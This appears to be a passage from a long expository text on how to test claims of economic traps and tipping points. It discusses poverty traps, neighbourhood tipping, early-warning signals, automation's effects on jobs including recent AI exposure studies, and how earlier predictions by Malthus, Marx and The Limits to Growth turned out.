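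*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) used a programme run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation. In 2007, BRAC offered very poor women in randomly chosen areas training and a choice of assets worth about $490, adjusted for local prices. Ninety-one percent chose a cow. Before then, households in these villages mostly had productive assets worth either around $15 or around $35,000. The transfer moved more than 3,000 households into the gap between these levels, where researchers would normally find hardly any households to observe.

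The dividing line was about $504 including the gift, slightly more than the price of a cow. Over the next four years, households above it increased their assets by 16 percent on average, while those below it lost 14 percent. The gap kept widening over eleven years, and households that started above the line acquired land and moved into better-paid work.

About a third of the households stayed below the line despite the gift, most of them because they had owned nothing before. The typical cow was worth only about $16 less than the threshold, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. Balboni and colleagues think the need for this extra equipment is the most likely reason for the trap. Without a cart to take milk to a distant market, where it sells for more, a family may earn too little to keep the cow healthy, and nobody will rent them a cart for one day a week.

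BRAC gave out cows at random, but cart ownership was not randomized, so families that already owned a cart might have been more capable to begin with. In villages that had not yet joined the programme, households with the same small head start did no better than those without it. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a talent for keeping cows would show only in people who had cows.

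Balboni and colleagues therefore also compared households with the same assets but different prospects. If there is a trap, families who can earn more from a cow should need fewer assets to escape it. The threshold was lower in villages where cows were more profitable, and for women with some schooling. These differences and the sharp split around $504 make a trap the better explanation.

Every recipient got both a cow and training, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also does not show that other poor people face a similar trap. In these villages, better work required an expensive animal that nobody could buy in parts, and few people could borrow the money for one.

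### How common are poverty traps?

In *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (2014), Aart Kraay and David McKenzie reviewed the evidence and concluded that the stagnant incomes predicted by standard models of poverty traps are quite rare. They found mixed evidence for the mechanisms that those models rely on.

This is consistent with the later result from Bangladesh, since traps can be rare overall and still exist in a particular place. Balboni and colleagues list several studies that followed income or assets over time and found no threshold. They also list some that found thresholds in South Africa, in remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar, and among Ethiopian herders, whose small herds tend to shrink while larger ones grow.

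Some of the negative findings may come from weak tests. If households move away from a threshold, an ordinary survey will include very few near it. Temporary changes in fortune or errors in the answers can also make families that start with more appear to fall back. So a survey that finds no threshold is weaker evidence against one than recovery from a large shock. But someone who proposes a new trap still can't assume that such traps are common. They have to say what people would need in order to escape, such as the cow and cart in Bangladesh, and why people can't acquire it gradually.

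### Neighbourhoods that tip

Sudden jumps are the most familiar sign of a threshold, partly because of economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of neighbourhood change. In the model, white residents of an American neighbourhood differ in how large a minority share they will accept. When the least tolerant leave and minority families replace them, the minority share rises and may exceed what the next least tolerant residents will accept. Beyond a tipping point, all the white residents eventually leave, even if many would have been happy in a mixed neighbourhood.

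In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for tipping points in census data from 1970 to 2000. For each city, they searched for a neighbourhood minority share beyond which the white population grew much more slowly, or shrank, over the following decade. Such a search can find a break even in random numbers, so they located the break using some of the neighbourhoods and tested it on the others. Most cities had a tipping point, at a minority share between 5 and 20 percent. It was higher in cities where white residents held more tolerant views. Rents and house prices showed little sign of a jump at the tipping point.

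William Easterly's *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009) used census data for the same period and reached a different conclusion. In Schelling's model, a nearly all-white neighbourhood should be stable and a mixed one unstable. Easterly found more white flight from neighbourhoods that started with a high share of white residents than from mixed ones.

Both findings can be right because Card and his colleagues tested for a break at one point, while Easterly tested whether neighbourhoods across the whole range moved as the model predicts. White residents may leave faster once the minority share passes 10 percent without the neighbourhood ever becoming entirely segregated. The break is good evidence that people respond to who their neighbours are. To show two stable states, researchers would also have to follow neighbourhoods past the break and find where they settle.

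A jump in a single series is even weaker evidence. If bus use halves in one year, the town may have crossed a threshold, or a large employer may have closed. To tell which, the analyst needs to know whether the cause was equally sudden.

### Committed minorities in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can choose the size of the push. Damon Centola and colleagues did this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs, saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people told to always use a different name.

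The committed minority made up 15 to 35 percent of a group. Minorities smaller than about a quarter failed to change the convention, and larger ones overturned it. This is direct evidence of two stable states and a threshold, because the group could have settled on either name and the researchers controlled what pushed it from one to the other.

Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to vary with the setting, so a quarter of the population may not be enough to change every custom. The participants had no reason to prefer the old name, and they lost nothing by switching once others had switched. A group defending its income or religion would presumably be harder to persuade.

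*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, reports experiments that come closer to a bad steady state. Participants lost money if they broke with the majority, while the benefit of a new norm gradually grew. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96 percent of cases. Many groups kept the old norm after it had become harmful, but most abandoned it when the researchers helped members see that others would also gain from the change.

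### Slow recovery as a warning sign

All these tests look for a threshold after a system has crossed it. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed a way to detect some thresholds beforehand, by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances.

In the bus model, if a breakdown takes a few extra buses off the road, the service recovers faster the more the council's effort (b) outweighs the reinforcing loop. That margin shrinks to zero as b falls toward 0.87, where the good state disappears.

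| Council's effort (b) | Time for half of a small extra loss to disappear |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 months |
| 1 | 1.5 months |
| 0.88 | 5.9 months |

The number of buses would give little warning, because the good state itself moves only slightly over this range.

An analyst can detect slow recovery from ordinary monthly fluctuations, without waiting for a breakdown. When recovery is slow, more of each month's disturbance remains the next month, so successive months are more alike. If the model is subject to small random disturbances, the correlation between one month and the next rises from 0.62 when b is 1 to 0.89 when b is 0.88. The disturbances also accumulate, which makes the variance of the number of buses about four times as large.

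Using slow recovery as a warning of a threshold requires a long and detailed record. Twenty annual figures would rarely be enough to measure a change in correlation with confidence. The system also has to approach the threshold slowly, since a single large shock can carry it over without warning. Slow recovery doesn't prove that a threshold exists, because a loop with a constant gain just below one also settles slowly.

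Financial markets have records long enough for the test. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined five American and European share indices before major crashes of the past century in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016). Recovery did not slow before the crashes, although prices did become more variable. They concluded that larger shocks had probably caused the crashes, rather than an approaching tipping point, and warned that rising variability can also produce false alarms.

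### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) why it is misleading to test a warning sign by collecting past collapses and checking whether the sign came first.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 towns lose their bus service, and that recovery slowed beforehand in 16 of them. A researcher who studied only those 20 towns would find slowed recovery before 80 percent of the losses. But if recovery also slowed in 98 of the 980 towns that kept their buses, then only 16 of the 114 towns with slowed recovery, or 14 percent, lost their service. Concluding from the 80 percent figure that a town with slowed recovery will probably lose its buses is the same mistake a prosecutor makes by arguing that a defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be likely if he were.

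Boettiger and Hastings found a further problem, which adding up false alarms in this way does not reveal. They simulated systems whose conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, and selected the runs that crossed a threshold by chance. Common warning signs appeared in these runs more often than they should have. To cross by chance, a system usually needs several disturbances in the same direction, and such a sequence looks much like slow recovery. So even a careful historian who studied only collapses could find warning signs when no tipping point had been approaching.

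The remedy is to choose cases before knowing how they ended. The Japanese studies included cities whether or not they recovered. Bleakley and Lin likewise started from the places where rivers cross the fall line, then checked for towns. If they had started from today's cities and looked for past portages, they would have missed every portage town that had died. A study of institutions that lost control to machines, or of nations that declined, should also include those that faced similar pressures and avoided that outcome.

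### Which test suits which claim

The table matches the tests to the four forms of claim. None of the tests can show that an outcome is inefficient, because that requires evidence about what people would gain if they all acted differently.

| Test | Form of claim it can support | Form of claim it can count against |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a place after a large temporary shock | Two stable states, if the change outlasts the shock | Two stable states, if the place recovers from a shock bigger than the claimed threshold |
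| Check what happens when the original cause disappears | Two stable states, if the outcome stays the same | A moving steady state that depends on that cause |
| Compare paths from either side of a level | Two stable states, if both groups settle; a runaway, if the losses of one group keep growing | One outcome that everybody reaches wherever they start |
| Look for a jump at a particular level | Two stable states or a runaway, if other evidence shows where the movement ends | Two stable states or a runaway, if movement is no faster beyond the claimed threshold |
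| Add a committed minority to a group | Two stable states, for conventions like the one tested | A single possible outcome, if the group switches and stays switched |
| Measure recovery from small disturbances | A moving steady state that is nearing a tipping point | The same claim, if recovery stays fast throughout a long record |

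## Measuring job displacement against new work

A factory that buys welding robots may lay off 50 welders and hire 20 people to program and repair the robots, a net loss of 30 jobs. Another factory may lay off 500 people and hire 470, with the same net loss. If each hired 10% fewer people, the first would lose 32 jobs and the second 77. Net employment doesn't show how easily the balance could change, so anyone testing a claim about automation and work needs to measure displacement and new work separately.

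### Productivity, displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides technology's effect on the demand for labour, measured by the total wages employers pay, into three main parts. Displacement by machines lowers that total, while reinstatement through new tasks raises it. The productivity effect also raises it, because firms that produce more cheaply sell more and need more people for the tasks machines can't do.

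Suppose a chain of bakeries earns $100 million a year after paying for its ingredients, and $60 million of that goes to its workers. New machines take over tasks that earned workers $6 million, a displacement effect of −10 percent. The chain also starts making custom cakes, which creates tasks that earn workers $3 million, a reinstatement effect of +5 percent. Workers now receive 57 percent of the chain's income. If that income grows by 4 percent, total wages are 0.57 × $104 million, or $59.3 million, about 1 percent less than before. Income would have had to grow by 5.3 percent to keep total wages level.

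If two machines replace the same number of workers, the one that cuts costs a lot can hurt workers less than the one that saves very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so" technology.

The table gives their estimates for the United States as annual percentage changes in total wages per capita. It omits the smaller effects of shifts between industries and of changes in the relative cost of labour and machines.

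| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about +2.4 | about +1.5 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Until 1987, new tasks made up for almost all the displacement. After that, displacement outpaced new tasks, and the net effect reduced the demand for labour by 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over thirty years. Total wages still grew because the productivity effect was larger than this loss. Slower productivity growth held wages back by about 0.9 points a year, compared with about 0.3 points for the change in tasks.

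No statistical office counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer changes in them from the share of each industry's income that goes to labour. They remove the part of any change in that share that wages and the cost of capital can explain, then count a remaining fall over five years as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement. If an industry automates old tasks and creates new ones in the same five years, this method captures only the difference, so both estimates are probably too low. However, the displacement estimate could also be too high, because labour's share falls when firms gain the power to charge higher prices, even if no machine has replaced anybody.

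### Counting new job titles

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new work more directly. When Americans write their occupation on a census form, clerks match it to a list of about 30,000 job titles. If the clerks keep seeing a job that isn't on the list, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "sommelier" in 2010 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The researchers compared each edition of the list with the one before and discarded titles that were only new wordings, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

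Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 40 percent of its workers did new work. They checked this assumption against the original 1940 census forms and found that occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but the number rose less than one for one.

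The 60 percent figure also doesn't mean that 60 percent of people would have been out of work without the new titles, since a solar electrician might have been an ordinary electrician instead. The bureau rarely removes a title from the list, so the list can't be used to count jobs that have died out. It can show that new work keeps appearing, but not whether it appears as fast as old work disappears.

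To study both forces, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, since it could then make that product better or more varied. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the tasks of laundry workers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the services of nail technicians.

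Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents. They found that augmentation created new job titles and raised employment in the occupations it affected, while automation lowered employment and created no new titles.

Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980, it has mostly been well-paid professional work or, for people without a degree, low-paid work in personal and health services. Automation also seems to have reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than before, while augmentation has not raised it more. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar shift in quite different data, which makes the finding more credible.

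The creation of new work also depends on demand. Import competition from China slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit, and population changes that increased demand for an occupation sped it up. So new work could offset less displacement just when people are losing income and buying less.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group, and many cleaners and manual workers are in the least exposed.

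Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

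The 19 percent is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of them whom AI put out of work. Suppose 100 young people have exposed jobs and 100 have other jobs. If ten of the first group had taken other jobs instead, the numbers would be 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent with everybody still employed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, while employment in every older age group grew.

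The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs left or were dismissed less often than before. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Both findings are consistent with AI displacing young workers by reducing hiring, which would not appear in layoff figures.

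But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The next table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, before and after adjusting for some of these differences. It covers firms with records going back to 2018, and the ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, percentage points | Range |
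|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education reduces the estimate the most. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, education is part of how AI causes harm, and the adjustment hides a real effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a separate cause, and the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

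Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. By November 2022, however, they had already returned to their 2018 and 2019 level relative to other jobs. The end of the boom can't easily explain the further drop of 17 or 18 points that followed.

A more serious concern is that the finding may not hold outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, and changes in how the survey weights its answers may account for some of that difference. So the evidence for a gap is good in white-collar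 industries but weak for the economy as a whole.

### Remote work and other explanations

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that remote work accounts for much of the effect on junior hiring that others attribute to AI. New employees learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may find beginners less worth hiring. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

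Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They defined "junior" by age, while the earlier study used the role's seniority, so the two may partly measure different things. Among young workers in jobs that can't be done at home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. This is better evidence that remote work isn't the only cause, though remote work could still explain part of the gap in other jobs.

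It is also uncertain when AI began to matter. *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Stanford researchers' follow-up in February widened the range of dates when AI could first have had a meaningful effect, so that it now runs from 2022 to 2024. If AI had no meaningful effect until 2024, something else must have caused the first part of the divergence.

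Figures for graduates as a whole are a weaker test. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause. But many people without degrees work in exposed jobs, such as clerk or receptionist. In the payroll data, among occupations that employ few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* has a stronger argument. Recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers before the pandemic, and only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. An older trend therefore probably explains some of their unemployment, though AI could have added to it since.

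Payroll records also miss graduates who never find a job. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this by measuring each degree subject's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates took before language models spread. A computing graduate who ends up working in a café still counts as exposed. This method can show whether AI-exposed subjects became a worse route into work, but a slump in technology hiring unrelated to AI would affect many of the same graduates.

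Comparing firms gives almost the opposite picture. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. The firms that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. The economist Anders Humlum concludes that heavy users of AI are "hiring more than anyone else".

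That counts against the idea that firms buying AI must shrink. It doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall, because fast-growing firms may be the ones that can afford a lot of AI. They may also take customers from rivals, which then hire fewer people. To measure the overall effect, a study would have to include those rivals, and ideally find firms that got access to AI for reasons unrelated to their growth.

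All these studies measure employment, which is the combined result of displacement, reinstatement and the productivity effect. The census list of job titles is too slow to help yet, because the bureau adds a new kind of job only after it becomes common. The American data can therefore show that some young people were finding fewer openings in exposed work by 2026, but not how much new work AI has created.

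### Do recessions speed up automation?

The demand-spiral models of CitriniResearch and Chen depend on falling sales leading to more automation. Past recessions offer some evidence that this happens. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) reports that Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied the share of Americans employed in jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. They found that 88 percent of the decline in that share between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months just before and after. The three recessions lasted 34 months in total, about a tenth of the period. Even with a full year added before and after each one, they cover less than a third of it.

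This shows when the jobs disappeared, but not that recessions increased the total number lost. If a firm would have replaced ten clerks over ten years but instead replaces them all in a recession, it ends up with the same number of clerks. *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) offers one explanation for this bunching. In its model, reorganising a business interrupts production, and the firm loses less output when it has few orders to fill.

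Comparing places gives better evidence of cause. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn examined job adverts in American cities after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Employers in the cities it hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and still had higher requirements at the end of 2015. The same cities and firms tended to invest more in equipment. Having more applicants to choose from wouldn't by itself explain the investment or why the higher requirements lasted.

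Other countries don't show the same pattern in employment. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries. They found that employment had not recently recovered more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. So the link from recessions to automation has reasonable support in the United States, but it may depend on American conditions, such as how easily firms can dismiss workers.

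A full loop would also require that the extra automation lower people's total income even after they have found other work, that spending fall as a result, and that firms respond by automating again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 5 percent fall in sales leads firms to permanently automate away an extra 1 percent of jobs. If wages are 60 percent of all income and the people affected recover half their pay, total income falls by 0.3 percent. If spending falls by the same proportion, the loop's gain is 0.3/5, or 0.06, and repeated rounds increase the original 5 percent fall to 5.3 percent. For this loop alone to cause a runaway, the same 5 percent fall in sales would have to remove more than 16.7 percent of jobs.

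A small gain matters more when other loops are also running. In an ordinary recession, people who lose their jobs for any reason spend less, which costs other people their jobs. If that loop has a gain of 0.5, it doubles the original fall, and adding 0.06 to the gain raises the multiple from 2 to about 2.3. New work may also appear more slowly when demand is weak, as it did in the occupations exposed to Chinese imports, which would raise the multiple a little further.

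AI might behave differently from earlier technology. NPR notes that a recession could leave firms with less money to spend on AI. But if an AI boom collapsed because suppliers had undercut one another's prices, the remaining suppliers might keep selling AI cheaply. Replacing people would then cost less just as firms were looking for savings.

### How long new work stays with people

The balance between displacement and new work has already shifted once, around the late 1980s, so its earlier stability is poor evidence that it will hold. AI could also change how long people keep a new task before machines can do it, and job titles don't show this.

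Suppose new tasks equal to 1 percent of all work appear every year. If people keep each one for 40 years, these tasks make up 40 percent of all work at any time. If machines take each one over after five years, they make up only 5 percent. A count of new job titles would be the same in both cases. People would also have less reason to train in the second case, since a two-year course is hard to justify for a job that lasts five years.

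In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models the extreme case, an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Growth would stall without what he calls bottleneck work, but it can continue without supplementary work. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Their pay then approaches the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, because employers needn't pay more than that.

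In his model, labour's share of income approaches zero, though wages need not fall. If people earn $60 of every $100 an economy produces, and output grows tenfold while their earnings stay the same, their share drops from 60 to 6 percent. In the terms of the gradual disempowerment thesis, this is relative but not absolute disempowerment, at least for people who can still find work at the old wage.

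Others expect human work to last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology, people's general abilities led to continued employment and rising real wages, though they make no forecast for AI. Economists' standard argument from comparative advantage is that even if machines are better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use machines where they are furthest ahead and leave other tasks to people. This is a good argument that there will be jobs, but it doesn't establish what they will pay, and Restrepo's result allows for such jobs too.

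A better answer to Restrepo is that some customers want a person to serve them. If people always spent 20 percent of their income on services they would accept only from other people, workers would receive 20 percent of all income however much computing power there was. His premise that computers can do all valuable work would then be false. The census list offers some support, because titles such as "tattooer", "sommelier" and "drama therapist" seem to come more from changing tastes and rising incomes than from new machines.

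New jobs that appeared when no machine could do them well don't show that customers would pay extra for a person once a machine could. Researchers could study services where a good, cheap machine is already available and track the share of spending that still goes to people as prices fall. If that share held steady as incomes rose, human work could keep a lasting place in the economy. If it kept shrinking, a growing list of new job titles would be weak evidence that human work will keep that place.

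## How earlier predictions of this kind turned out

Nobody can yet check whether people will keep a lasting share of paid work. But writers have predicted for more than two centuries that economic forces would lead society to a bad end, and some of those predictions are old enough to test. The table lists five of the best known.

| Prediction | Claimed process | End state | Date given | Result so far |
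|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus (1798) | Higher wages let more children survive, and the extra workers bring wages down | Most people stay close to subsistence | None | Wrong for industrial countries |
| Marx (1867–1894) | Competing firms buy ever more machinery, which lowers the rate of profit and worsens crises | Capitalism breaks down | None | Has not happened |
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | Growth feeds further growth until resources run short or pollution builds up | Population and industry fall steeply | Within a hundred years | Undecided |
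| Turchin (2010) | Low wages enlarge the elite, whose members fight over too few positions | Growing political instability | 2010 to 2020 | Protests and riots increased |
| Piketty (2014) | Wealth earns income, which its owners add to their wealth | Inherited fortunes dominate | This century | Undecided |

### Malthus and a link that changed sign

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population keeps doubling, while the food supply grows only by a fixed amount. His example starts with seven million people in Britain and enough food for all of them. If the population doubles every 25 years and the food supply grows by the original amount each time, a century later there are 112 million people and food for 35 million. Malthus didn't expect the population to get that far. He expected hunger, disease and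 late marriage to hold it down, so that wages could never stay high for long:

wages → (+) surviving children → (+) workers → (−) wages

This chain has one negative link, so it is a balancing loop. It would keep people poor by undoing every improvement, so a bad steady state can persist without a reinforcing loop.

Malthus's chain describes England before 1800 fairly well. Plague killed a third or more of the population in 1348 and 1349, the survivors' wages rose, and wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1901, however, Britain had about 37 million people, over three times as many as in 1801, and their wages bought much more. Output per worker had grown faster than the population, and families had been getting smaller since the 1870s even though incomes were rising. If higher wages lead to fewer children instead of more, the chain has two negative links and becomes a reinforcing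 loop in which high wages help to keep wages high. Wages were only one reason for smaller families, but higher wages were clearly no longer leading to larger ones. Nobody could have predicted this change from the earlier data, even though centuries of it supported Malthus.

David Ricardo, another English economist, predicted in 1817 that landowners would take a growing share of national income. Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) point out in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* that rents had been rising rapidly when he wrote. Land's share of income soon began to fall, and from the 1870s rents themselves fell for about sixty years. Parliament contributed to this by abolishing the tariffs on imported grain in 1846, which made bread cheaper and reduced the rent landowners could charge.

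### Marx on profits, wages and monopoly

Karl Marx argued in the third volume of *Capital* (1894) that only workers' labour creates profit, while machines pass on only their own cost. In his example, a firm pays £100 in wages, uses £50 of machinery and materials, and makes £100 in profit. Its rate of profit is 100/150, or 67 percent. Competition makes firms use more machinery, and when the firm uses £400 of machinery and materials with the same wages and profit, the rate falls to 100/500, or 20 percent.

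Marx called the fall in the rate of profit only a tendency because he saw other forces opposing it. He listed six, including harder work, lower wages, cheaper machinery and foreign trade. In his example, halving the price of the machinery raises the rate from 20 to 33 percent. If each worker also yields twice as much profit, the rate returns to 67 percent. Marx didn't measure these forces, so we can't tell from his argument whether the rate of profit will rise or fall.

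The economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if firms adopt only machines that cut their costs, and real wages stay the same, the general rate of profit rises. Some Marxists dispute his assumptions. If the assumptions hold, new machinery can lower the rate of profit only if real wages rise, and Marx is often read as predicting that they wouldn't.

Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the British rate of profit was fairly low in the late eighteenth century, rose to about 25 percent around 1870, and then settled near 20 percent until the First World War. It doesn't seem to have fallen in the twentieth century either. Whether profit rates fell depends partly on the measure, however. Andrew Kliman, a Marxist economist, divides American profits by what firms originally paid for their equipment, and finds a long decline after the Second World War. A claim about the rate of profit therefore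 has to specify the measure in advance.

Marx can be read as predicting that workers' real wages would stagnate under capitalism or, more weakly, that only their share of national income would fall. British real wages had probably been rising for two decades when he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. Labour's share had fallen to under half by 1870, but rose to two-thirds in the twentieth century.

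His prediction that a few firms would come to dominate each industry looked right for a while. By the end of the 1890s, several American companies, including Standard Oil, controlled more than 70 percent of their markets. Under pressure from voters and reformers, the government then broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and founded the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, and concentration fell.

Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that general laws of capitalism fail because they leave out how technology and political institutions change, partly in response to the process the laws describe. In Britain, for example, Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833, limited the hours of women and teenagers in textile mills in 1847, and gave many more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Workers with the vote could press for laws that raised their wages.

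Acemoglu and Robinson's argument explains the failed predictions well, but it doesn't show that politics will always correct a harmful trend. They stress that the reforms were not inevitable. While American reformers were curbing the monopolies, inequality in Mexico kept growing under the dictator Porfirio Díaz, until revolution broke out in 1910. Their argument is a good reason to reject a forecast that ignores institutions. To justify a hopeful forecast instead, we would need to know which institutions will respond and why.

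### Crises that did not end the system

Marx's followers also expected each crisis to be worse than the last, until one ended capitalism. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, counts at least fifteen occasions since 1848 when people announced the final crisis. American recessions haven't become longer since 1873, but a short recession can still be deep. The 2020 recession lasted only two months and was among the sharpest on record.

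One of Ova's explanations is that institutions learn. After banks began failing in large numbers in 1930, the American government took 816 days to announce a backstop for the whole banking system. It took 18 days in 2008 and two in 2023. Ova admits that each faster rescue also extends the promise of a rescue and gives banks less reason to be careful.

Another explanation is that governments can increase or reduce redistribution without changing the economic system. The evidence comes from Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everybody has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. In 2019, the coefficients for income before taxes and benefits were almost identical in the United States (0.505), Britain (0.508) and Finland (0.512). After taxes and benefits, they were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Pensioners with little market income distort the first set of figures, but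 the second set shows how much governments can affect inequality.

In Ova's model, the rich allow just enough redistribution to prevent a revolt. Wealth grows more concentrated unless people keep up the political work of taxing and sharing it. Ova gives Russia before 1917 and Germany between 1929 and 1933 as cases where this mechanism failed and the regime fell.

The model is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests, because Ova counts only a permanent breakdown of the economy or a permanent replacement of market prices by some other system as collapse. A country where nearly everybody had lost their political influence would still count as having survived. Ova also argues that personalised media make mass revolt harder to organise, since people no longer see what everyone else is seeing. If that is right, the rich could redistribute less without risking a revolt, and the system would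 survive partly by treating most people worse. Ova says that a persistent system need not be a good one, and that the claim of persistence would fail if redistribution stopped responding to unrest.

### The Limits to Growth

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and colleagues expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years if nothing changed. They used a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the model, factories produce the equipment for more factories, which is a reinforcing loop. Scarcity and pollution act as balancing loops that slow growth, but they act late, so the economy grows past what the planet can support and then shrinks. In the standard run, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century and population falls later.

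*The Limits to Growth* (1972) calculated that, if consumption kept growing, known oil reserves would last 20 years, and reserves five times as large would last 50. Neither figure was a forecast, but people often mock the book for predicting that oil would run out by 1992.

More serious critics attacked the balancing loops. The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that an earlier version of the model used no real data to set its relationships. Economists also complained that it lacked prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more copper, recycle it or use something else. A group at the University of Sussex found that the collapse disappeared if technology improved resource supply and pollution control by a small percentage every year. Defenders of the book reply that nobody can count on such improvement continuing forever or arriving in time. The two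 sides disagree about how strong a counteracting force is and how long it takes to act, and the model's structure can't settle that.

Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with real data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021). Of the two that fitted best, one assumes twice the original resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. In the other, which assumes very fast technological progress, growth stops and output declines without a collapse. The scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so we can't tell from earlier data which one we are in, although newspapers reported that the data supported the prediction of collapse. The model reproduced several decades of growth, but that is poor evidence about the turning point, which is what people disagree about.

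### Piketty on wealth

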